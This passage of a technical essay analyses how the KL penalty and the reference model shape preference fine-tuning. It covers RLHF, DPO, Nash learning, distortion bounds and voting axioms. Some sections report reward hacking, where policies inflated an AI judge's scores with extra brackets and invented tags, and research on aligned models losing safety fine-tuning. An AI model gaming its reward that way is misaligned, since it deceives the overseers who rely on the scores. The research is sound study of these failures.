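The conditional method did better in every row, reducing the divergence by up to 41%. But the remaining divergences are large. Even the best is about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always picks the same one of two responses when people are evenly split between them. In the rows for β = 0.1, the target also differs from the public's proportions. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before computing the target, so a 60/40 split becomes a target of 98/2.

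As a side effect, the method also lengthened responses. At β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the Llama model's responses averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under the KL penalty. A likely reason is that the entropy bonus is summed over tokens, so longer responses get a larger bonus.

### Separating variety from the reference

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a less drastic change, which keeps the reference but gives variety its own coefficient. This is the entropy bonus η discussed earlier, set much higher than is usual in reinforcement learning. When β + η = 1 and people choose y with probability p(y), the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^β·p(y). In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the policy produces y₁ 55% of the time under the 10/90 reference and 65% under the 90/10 one. The small differences from 60% come from the reference and shrink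 as β does. The standard penalty at β = 0.1 gives 86% and 99.8%.

In practice, full proportionality lowered the quality of the text, and the method worked best at settings between the standard penalty and β + η = 1. Even so, the method degraded quality more slowly than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text from a trained model.

The form of the penalty matters as well. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that its penalty acts like the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), once training has settled, and that the result is no longer a geometric average. With groups of two and a 60/40 public, their analysis implies that the settled policy satisfies

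π(y₁)·[1 − 0.2·π(y₂)/β] = π_ref(y₁),

where 0.2 is the majority's margin. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a widely used training library, y₁ gets 82% under the 10/90 reference and 98% under the 90/10 one. However rare y₁ is under the reference, as long as its probability isn't zero, the policy gives it at least 80%. Under the standard penalty with the same β and Bradley–Terry rewards, a response with a reference probability of one in a million would get about 2.5%.

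Another option is to train several policies. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of reward functions such that, for any two responses, the share of functions preferring one matches the share of annotators who do. Each function then produces its own policy. If 60% of the functions strongly favour y₁, and β is small enough for each policy to follow its own reward, picking a policy at random for each conversation gives y₁ about 60% of the time under any of the three references in the table. This takes an arithmetic average of the policies, so no single extreme policy can dominate. The method needs neither annotators' identities nor predefined groups, and the paper proves that a small set of functions can be enough.

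### Proportions of what?

Matching the public's preferences has a clear meaning when there are two responses, but not when there are three or more. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define proportionality by first choices, so a response that 30% of people rank first should appear about 30% of the time. They point out that pairwise comparisons don't determine these shares. Suppose half of the public ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and nobody puts B first. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pairwise vote is still a tie, but half the public puts B first. Preference matching gives each response a probability of one third in both cases.

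Kim and colleagues work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy that gives every group at least a guaranteed fraction of its share. The guarantee covers only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second gets no protection.

A policy that matches preferences over texts can also favour a view because there are more ways to word it. Suppose that 60% of people favour one view and 40% another, but the first has one good wording and the second has a hundred equally good ones. The policy gives each wording of the second view two-thirds as much probability as the single wording of the first, so it expresses the minority view 98.5% of the time. A reference model partly corrects this, because it divides a view's probability among its wordings. Without the reference, we would need another way to decide which texts count as the same answer.

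### When should outputs mirror the public?

Proportional output is only one of several reasonable goals, and some of them conflict. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats two goals as desirable. The first is that a model should always give the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a majority vote, when one exists. The second is preference matching. In the 60/40 example, the first goal requires y₁ every time and the second requires it 60% of the time. The paper studies methods that train a policy to do at least as well as rival policies in pairwise votes, and finds that many of these methods achieve the first goal but none can guarantee the second in general.

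Kim and colleagues object to always following the majority because a small change in votes can reverse the outcome. If support for y₁ rises from just under half to just over half, the policy switches from never producing it to always producing it. A small group could cause that switch by misreporting its preferences. Under proportional output, the same change in votes would hardly alter the policy.

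But each user normally sees one response. If a random user from the 60/40 public asks the question, a proportional policy gives the response that user prefers 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a policy that always gives y₁ does so 60% of the time. Mirroring the public makes the model's overall output more representative, but makes a random user slightly less likely to get the response they prefer. That may be worth it when the overall mix of responses matters, for example when one model writes a large share of what people read about a political question, but it is hard to defend to someone who only wanted advice on their own case.

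Why annotators disagree matters more than how much they disagree. If 60% of annotators know the right dose of a medicine and 40% are mistaken, a model that mirrors them gives the wrong dose 40% of the time. Sharpening helps here because it acts like a majority vote that filters out errors. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* notes that annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset it used, and that much of this is thought to be random noise. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion.

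Even on questions of opinion, people may want a model to do something other than reflect their views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from political theory and compares how models answer in two roles on policies such as the minimum wage. A delegate repeats what people say they want, while a trustee judges what would serve them. A model with proportional output acts as a delegate, which does not suit a user who wants its judgement.

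The case for variety is stronger when none of the options is wrong. If people don't mind which of two synonyms a writer uses, a model that always picks the same one makes everybody's prose more alike. Variety also helps when a user can try many answers and check them. On the hardest grade-school math problems, the method with separate coefficients beat ordinary DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did better on easy problems.

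A strong penalty can also preserve variety, but that variety comes from the reference rather than the public. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. On the PantryPlan task, where the initial model already gave varied answers, the model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 kept a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for rehearsal, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for rehearsal.

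On a contested political question, a developer can often avoid choosing between the majority's answer and a random draw, because one response can describe both views and say how many people hold each, so that every user sees the minority's position. But the optimal policy may still rarely give this response if the reference rarely does. Suppose people prefer it to a one-sided answer by two to one, but the reference produces it a hundredth as often. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives one such response for every fifty one-sided answers. At β = 0.1, it gives about ten for every one-sided answer.

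## Does the KL penalty help or hurt fair aggregation?

Proportional output is one standard for combining people's preferences, and how well the responses serve people on average is another. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has a measure for the second called distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to preference fine-tuning.

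In their model, each person has their own utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(κ·(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The choice sharpness κ measures how reliably votes follow utilities. At κ = 4.6, someone choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 to them picks the worthless one 1% of the time. Annotators compare responses drawn from a comparison distribution μ, and a training method receives only their votes. The method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

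### Borda counts and maximal lotteries

Standard reward modelling amounts to an old voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short proof. When developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to many people's votes, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to the observed one:

Borda(y) = Σ_z μ(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)).

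The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher reward. RLHF with no KL penalty therefore selects the Borda winner, as Kim and colleagues note.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses x, y, z and the other 40% rank them y, z, x, and that everyone votes without error. Response x beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers y to z, so if annotators see all three equally often, y has the best average win rate and the highest reward. If z makes up less than a fifth of the responses they see, x has the highest reward instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both problems among the known failures of Borda: it can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote, and adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner.

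*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. Given enough data, those predictions don't depend on which responses annotators saw. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise votes. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the one whose response people prefer wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the idea to Peter Fishburn's maximal lotteries of 1984, which later work rediscovered as the von Neumann winner. A maximal lottery always exists, even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

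Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. If the types are equally common, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each by two to one, and the equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. Making one type slightly rarer changes these shares slightly. Under a reward model, the same change makes one response the sole winner, while making that type slightly more common makes a different response win.

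The reference enters through a penalty on both players. Each player's payoff is its win rate, minus β times its own divergence from the reference, plus β times the opponent's. The equilibrium satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)/Z,

where P(y ≻ π) is how often people prefer y to a response drawn from the policy itself. This is a tilted policy whose reward is a win rate. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty with the conservative argument.

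Because a win rate can't exceed 1, a given β is a much stronger penalty here than in RLHF. With the 60/40 public and the 10/90 reference from the previous section, the majority's response has a win rate 0.1 higher than its rival's against any policy. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces the majority's response 23% of the time, compared with 86% under the standard penalty. At β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their main experiments, this rises to more than 99.99%.

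Those experiments, on summarising Reddit posts, also tested the reference as an opponent. The best policies were trained against a geometric mix of the current policy and the SFT model, with most of the weight on the current policy. Another policy was trained only to beat the SFT model. An AI judge preferred the best mixed-opponent policy to this one 84% of the time. The policy trained only to beat the SFT model even did so slightly less often than the best mixed-opponent policy (94% versus 98%). Munos and colleagues caution that the experiments weren't designed to show that Nash learning beats RLHF.

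### Some distortion is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

however many people vote. (The result is for large numbers of possible responses.) With more votes per person, the same bound applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

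The proof uses populations whose votes are uninformative. Take κ = 4.6, and let 19% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pairwise vote is a tie. Yet the special response has an average value of 0.19, while every other response averages 0.08. A method that relies only on these votes can find the special response only by luck.

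| Choice sharpness κ | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable voters make aggregation worse because their votes reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another. People make more mistakes when they care less about the choice, so mistakes carry information about the strength of a preference. Someone who always votes for the response they like better reveals nothing about how much better they like it.

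With no KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, and for large κ it is at least about twice that minimum. Nash learning guarantees exactly the minimum with any reference model, any KL budget τ and any comparison distribution that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

The proof is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve implies that

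P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4)·u(y₁) − (σ(κ) − 1/2)·u(y₂),

where P is the share of the public that prefers y₁ and u now stands for average utility. Let y₁ come from the Nash policy and y₂ from the policy with the highest average utility within the budget. That second policy is one of the opponents the Nash policy had to face, so the Nash policy at least ties with it and the left-hand side averages zero or more. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most κ/4 divided by σ(κ) − 1/2 times the Nash policy's, and this ratio is the unavoidable distortion. The argument needs only that mixing two permitted policies gives another permitted policy, so it works for a chi-squared limit too. For a penalty in place of a budget, the guarantee compares the trained policy with every policy that is no further from the reference.

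### How a KL limit can mislead RLHF

RLHF has no such protection, and Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with κ under a KL limit. Their construction has three responses, here called popular, decent and niche. In an illustration with κ = 4.6, 95% of people value them at 1, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The remaining 5% value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. The average utilities are therefore 0.95, 0.19 and 0.05.

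Now suppose that 98% of the responses shown to annotators are the popular one, and the other two make up 1% each. Both usually face the popular response and lose, but the niche response wins 5.9% of these comparisons because of its devoted minority, while the decent one wins only 4.8%. If people compared the decent and niche responses directly, 68% would choose the decent one, but annotators rarely see that pair. No set of rewards can fit all three win rates, so the fitted rewards are less accurate on the rare pair and rank the niche response slightly above the decent one.

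RLHF's rewards rank the decent and niche responses in the wrong order, but this does no harm without a KL limit, because the popular response has by far the highest reward and gets all the probability. Now suppose the reference produces the decent and niche responses about half the time each and almost never the popular one, and the KL budget is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is just enough to move all the probability to one of the two common responses, but far too little to make the popular response common. As the popular response's reference probability approaches zero, RLHF approaches always giving the niche response. This is worth 0.05 on average when 0.19 was achievable, a distortion of 3.8. Nash learning picks the decent response.

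Sharper choices make the failure much worse. At κ = 10, suppose the majority values the decent response at 0.1, the minority is 0.02% of the public, and the decent and niche responses each make up one in 100,000 of the responses shown to annotators. The same construction then gives a distortion of about 500, while Nash learning's bound is 5.

The theorem describes a worst case, though. In the example, if the reference gives the popular response a probability of one in a million, RLHF at κ = 4.6 uses most of its budget to raise that probability to 6.6%, and the distortion is only about 1.3. RLHF doesn't give the niche response 90% of the time until the popular response's reference probability falls to around 10⁻²⁴.

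A base model can give a whole response almost no probability. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, computed how several base models divide their probability among the four candidate responses to each prompt in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of people's rankings. Mistral Nemo gave one response a share of about 10⁻⁵⁰. A kind of answer that people can word in many ways is much less likely to have such a tiny probability.

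### Mismatch between the reference and the comparisons

In the example, annotators mostly saw a response that the reference model almost never produces. If the responses had been sampled from the reference model, nearly all comparisons would have been between the decent response and the niche one, and the rewards would have ranked the two correctly. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when μ and π_ref are the same.

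In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between μ and π_ref and isn't a basic property of the method. Let B be an upper bound on the log-ratio between μ and π_ref. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors. When μ and π_ref are the same, it is of order κ, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

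This is a substantial defence of RLHF, and developers can check whether it applies. For the popular response in the example, the log-ratio is 13.8 when the reference probability is one in a million, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Developers create a mismatch whenever they train on comparisons between responses that some other model wrote, or replace the reference without collecting new comparisons. The conservative argument was already a reason to use the model that wrote the compared responses as the reference, and fair aggregation is a separate one.

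Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any κ if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### What the penalty does to voting axioms

Social choice theorists judge voting rules not only by distortion, which is a single number, but also by axioms, which are properties any reasonable rule should have. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that penalizing deviation from a reference policy improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, but that the Borda count still violates key axioms under such a penalty. It concludes that developers should prefer Nash-type methods to standard RLHF.

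*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) credits Korkmaz with showing that the KL-penalised equilibrium satisfies several axioms. They include population consistency (if two groups separately arrive at the same lottery, so does their union), approximate resistance to strategic voting, and a "regularized" form of Pareto optimality. The ordinary Pareto axiom requires that a response get no probability if everyone likes it less than another, but with a KL penalty such a response always keeps some probability if the reference model gives it any. These guarantees don't hold for every choice of penalty.

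Holliday and colleagues make the reference's role explicit by treating each training method as a voting rule whose inputs are the ballots and a reference distribution. One axiom they study, monotonicity, requires that a response's probability not fall when a voter moves it up in their ranking and nothing else changes. DPO always satisfies this. Nash learning satisfies it for every reference and every set of rankings only if β is at least 1/8. This threshold rises to 3/8 if annotators' preferences need not form consistent rankings.

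A stronger penalty therefore improves the rule, but Munos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.008, far below either threshold. At β = 0.01, with a reference from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, Holliday and colleagues found a CoVal prompt where a response's probability fell from 59% to 45% when one voter ranked it higher. Such reversals also occur when the reference is uniform over the four responses. Among the prompts where a single voter could noticeably change the result, about 5% showed a violation at β = 0.01 and none did at β = 0.1.

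The stronger penalty also reduces the influence of the votes. Suppose there are two responses and everybody prefers the same one. Its win rate exceeds the other's by 0.5, which multiplies its odds under the reference by e^(0.5/β). That factor is 55 at β = 1/8 and 3.8 at β = 3/8. If the reference makes the favourite a hundred times rarer than its rival, the policy still produces the rival more often at either threshold. A rule that ignored the votes and returned the reference would also satisfy monotonicity, so satisfying this axiom is weak evidence that the penalty makes aggregation fairer.

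DPO violates two conditions that Borda satisfies. Positive involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks a response first not lower its probability, and negative involvement requires that adding one who ranks it last not raise it. At β = 0.1, with Mistral Nemo as the reference, one extra voter who ranked a response first lowered its probability from 87% to 27%. In another case, with Qwen2.5-7B, an extra voter who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7% to 99.9%. The extra ballot changes every fitted reward, so its lower rankings can help a rival more than its top ranking helps the favourite. At β = 0.1, the policy magnifies these changes by raising each ratio of fitted strengths to the tenth power.

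The reference clearly makes involvement violations more common. Holliday and colleagues found that DPO produced only negligible violations on CoVal with a uniform reference. With a non-uniform reference at β = 0.1, between 14% and 20% of the prompts sensitive to a single voter showed a violation. This is probably because one extra ballot can't change much when the votes clearly favour one response, but a lopsided reference can favour the other response and bring the contest close to a tie.

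The last axiom, commutativity, comes from the theory of belief. If a developer trains on one batch of votes, makes the result the new reference and trains on a second batch, the order of the batches shouldn't matter. For DPO it doesn't, because each batch multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on that batch. In Nash learning the factor also depends on the current policy, so the order can matter. On one prompt, reversing the order of two batches moved almost all the probability from one response to another. At β = 0.01, at least 18% to 21% of all prompts had some division of voters for which the order mattered.

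Bayesian updating gives the same result regardless of the order in which evidence arrives. The order dependence of Nash learning therefore counts against treating its reference model as a prior, even though the distortion bound favours the method. A developer who trains in stages would also have to justify whose votes to train on first.

When Holliday and colleagues fine-tuned real models, the results confirmed most of these calculations. DPO matched the theory closely, while Nash learning matched it less closely. In some cases, the theory predicted that nearly all the probability would go to a response that people strongly supported but the reference model nearly excluded. Training instead moved to a response that was more likely under the reference model. In such cases, the reference model has even more influence in practice than the formula predicts.

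Neither method does better on all of these axioms. Holliday and colleagues show that tilting the reference directly by Borda points satisfies monotonicity, involvement and commutativity at any strength. But Borda can reject a response that wins every head-to-head vote, which a maximal lottery never does. Whether Nash learning is the fairer method depends partly on which axioms one thinks matter.

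### Guarantees for groups

A policy can have low distortion on average and still treat some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* extends Nash learning's guarantee to individual groups by using information about users to give different groups different distributions of responses. Groups may overlap, so a developer can't train a separate policy for each one, and training one for every combination of groups would leave too few votes per policy. The method trains a single policy that takes account of a user's group memberships and learns from one comparison per person. As the number of votes grows, the policy's distortion for every named group falls to at most the level that is unavoidable for a whole population.

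The guarantee is stronger for groups that largely agree. If almost all of a group's members share a favourite response and the KL budget allows the policy to give it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed distribution, compared with about 78% under ordinary Nash learning.

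Every group still shares one reference model and one KL budget, and a group benefits from its own policy only as far as the budget allows that policy to move away from the reference model.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All of these distortion bounds compare a method with the best policy within the KL budget. If a policy outside the budget would make people much better off, the bounds don't include the loss from ruling it out.

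Suppose a product serves two groups, and each values its own favourite response at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0.1. The reference model almost always gives the first group's favourite, and the second group's only once in a million responses. Each group has its own policy, which maximises that group's utility within the budget. The first group gets a utility of 1 at any budget. The table shows the second group's results.

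| KL budget (nats) | How often the second group gets its favourite | Its average utility | Its distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.47 | 1 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Distortion is perfect in every row for both groups. But at a KL budget of 1 nat, the second group gets less than a fifth of what the first group gets, only because the reference model rarely produces the second group's favourite.

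Gölz and colleagues have a good reason for keeping the benchmark inside a fixed budget. They want to compare methods, and it would be unfair to penalize a method for not reaching a policy outside the budget. They also avoid a worse definition, in which the benchmark would be the best policy no further from the reference than the method's own output. Under that definition, a method that returned the reference regardless of the votes would score a perfect 1. But their own definition gives every method the same score when the budget is zero.

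A fuller measure of the loss would multiply the distortion by the ratio of the best average utility of any policy to the best within the KL budget. In the example with the popular, decent and niche responses, the best average utility was 0.95 without the budget and 0.19 within it, and RLHF achieved 0.05. The budget therefore accounts for a factor of 5 and RLHF for a factor of 3.8, or 19 in total. Nash learning removes the factor of 3.8 but leaves the factor of 5. Only a larger budget or a different reference model can reduce the factor of 5, and annotators' votes don't determine the budget or the reference model.

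## Can the reference be dropped, moved or chosen on purpose?

Annotators don't choose the reference model, but developers can train without one, replace it during training, or build one deliberately. Each option changes who sets the default.

### Losses without a reference

DPO scores each comparison by how far the policy has moved from the reference. The simplest loss without a reference uses only the policy's own probabilities:

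−log σ(β·log π(y_w) − β·log π(y_l)).

SimPO, the best-known method of this kind, also averages each log-probability over the response's length and requires a fixed margin between the two responses. The argument for such losses is that users see what the policy is likely to write, regardless of how much it has improved on a reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by SimPO's developers that, after DPO training, the response with the higher implicit reward is also the more probable in only about half of all pairs.

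For two responses, the loss above has the same optimum as DPO with a reference that makes them equally likely. If the public splits 60 to 40 between them and β = 0.1, the majority's response gets a probability of 98%, whichever one the SFT model preferred. But the comparisons cover a tiny share of possible responses, and the probabilities of all the others depend on the starting weights and how training happens to generalise.

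### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty when they train models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, omits the penalty and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so there is no need to keep it close. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, adds that keeping a copy of the reference uses computing power for little benefit.

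The fact that the policy moves far from the reference anyway is a weak reason to drop the reference, since it may just as well mean that the penalty was too small. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a better reason. A learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, but a program that checks a sum is right however far the policy moves. The conservative argument for staying near the reference assumes that the reward can be wrong elsewhere, so it doesn't apply to such a program.

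An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this directly. It trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a language model judge that could see the correct answer. Both rewards also gave points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

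| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty slowed the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty did far worse than it had before training. Policies had learned to inflate the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented tags.

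In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) also found that a lower β gave higher and more stable accuracy on mathematics problems. They note that interest in the penalty has been greatest for tasks without a checkable answer.

### Where developers keep it

DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences. Rules determine the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model scores general conversation using a separate rubric for each prompt. The developers keep the penalty for departing from the reference model, but report that different domains benefit from different strengths and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The reference's influence can therefore vary by subject, and a developer could use the same mechanism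 to give it less influence on political controversies than on tone.

Other developers keep a penalty for stability. Shah and colleagues let the model that generated the samples lag several updates behind the model in training, which is a common way to speed up large runs. With this lag, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with β = 0.005. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed at β = 0, and that even β = 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, 100 nats of divergence cancel only 0.01 of reward, so the reference has almost no influence on which policy is best. The benefit must come from the penalty's effect on the path that training takes, which is no reason to treat the reference's habits as a standard.

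*APO* (2025) found a different drawback to dropping the penalty. Without it, a model that handles images and text did better at visual mathematics but consistently worse on general benchmarks. A checkable reward covers only the task it checks, and the penalty was preserving the model's other abilities.

### What remains when the penalty is gone

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning starts from particular weights and trains on the policy's own samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this alone keeps a model close to where it started. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They made dozens of versions by SFT and dozens by reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, then tested them all on unrelated tasks.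 As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on the old tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of this forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The training method affected forgetting only through this distance. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

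Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training with a success-or-failure reward, the policy converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL. That policy is the starting model restricted to its successful responses. In the A/B/C example, suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. The closest correct policy is then (0, 0.83, 0.17), which is 1.20 nats from the reference. Always giving C is just as correct but is 3.00 nats away.

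This is consistent with the finding in *DAPO* and *Magistral* that policies move a long way. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, even the closest policy that always solves it is 6.9 nats away.

The policy (0, 0.83, 0.17) is also the limit of the penalised optimum as β shrinks to zero. Removing the penalty can therefore leave the reference's preference between correct answers unchanged, and real training may strengthen it. If training adjusts one free score for each response by plain gradient ascent, common correct answers receive more reinforcement than rare ones. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B has risen to 97% and C has dropped from 5% to less than 2%. This may partly explain why the runs of GX-Chen and colleagues settled on the number that was already more likely under the base model.

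The implicit default decides only between responses that tie for the highest reward, so with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, unpenalised training moves towards always producing C, even if the rewards are wrong. The default also depends on learning from the policy's own samples. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, the two that sampled from the current policy stayed close to the starting model, including one that ignored wrong answers. SFT and a version of SimPO, which both learned from fixed texts written elsewhere, moved much further from it for the same accuracy. Removing the reference from a loss on fixed data therefore preserves less of the old default than removing the penalty from reinforcement learning.

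### Reversion to pretraining

The pretraining distribution may be another implicit default. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to this distribution. They call this elasticity. Their theory treats training as compressing several datasets into one model. If the model is then trained on a small new dataset, its fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, so the fit to the alignment data worsens most.

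In their first experiment, they saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, collected responses from each, and trained the checkpoints on one another's responses. In all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse. The gap ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the result may only reflect earlier checkpoints writing more predictable responses.

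In the second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored higher before the second round of training but lower after it. Scores fell quickly during that round and then levelled off. The early fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

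This shows that a little data can undo a lot of fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour, because the second round of training pushed them towards the opposite behaviour, and pretrained models don't write only negative reviews or unsafe answers. Neutral data would be a better test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, claims that reversion is strongest for training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

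If Ji and colleagues are right, a company that fine-tunes an aligned model on its own documents could unintentionally restore some of the pretraining text's influence, and no one would have chosen that default or how strong it is.

### Moving the reference

A developer can keep the penalty and periodically make the current policy the new reference. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

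π_k ∝ π_(k−1)·exp(r/β) ∝ π_(k−2)·exp(2r/β) ∝ … ∝ π_ref·exp(k·r/β).

This is the optimum of a single round at strength β/k, as the earlier example of repeated tilts illustrated.

The restraint disappears gradually because distance is measured in each round only from the current reference. In the A/B/C example at β = 2, no round moves the policy more than 0.08 nats from its current reference, but after eight rounds the policy is 2.5 nats from the original and produces C 91% of the time.

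Some developers want the reference to restrain the policy less. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a KL penalty for stability and variety but finds that the penalty can dominate the objective late in training, so the policy barely changes. Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy lets learning continue.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resets were safer than a lower β, at least for summarising Reddit posts, although by this arithmetic they should be no safer. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model defined the true reward. The table shows how often the large model scored a policy's summary above a reference summary.

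| Model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β the researchers tried worked as well as resetting the reference. They also kept the original reference and lowered β in steps, so that each stage had the same ideal optimum as the corresponding reset. This helped, but less than resetting. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and a single run at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

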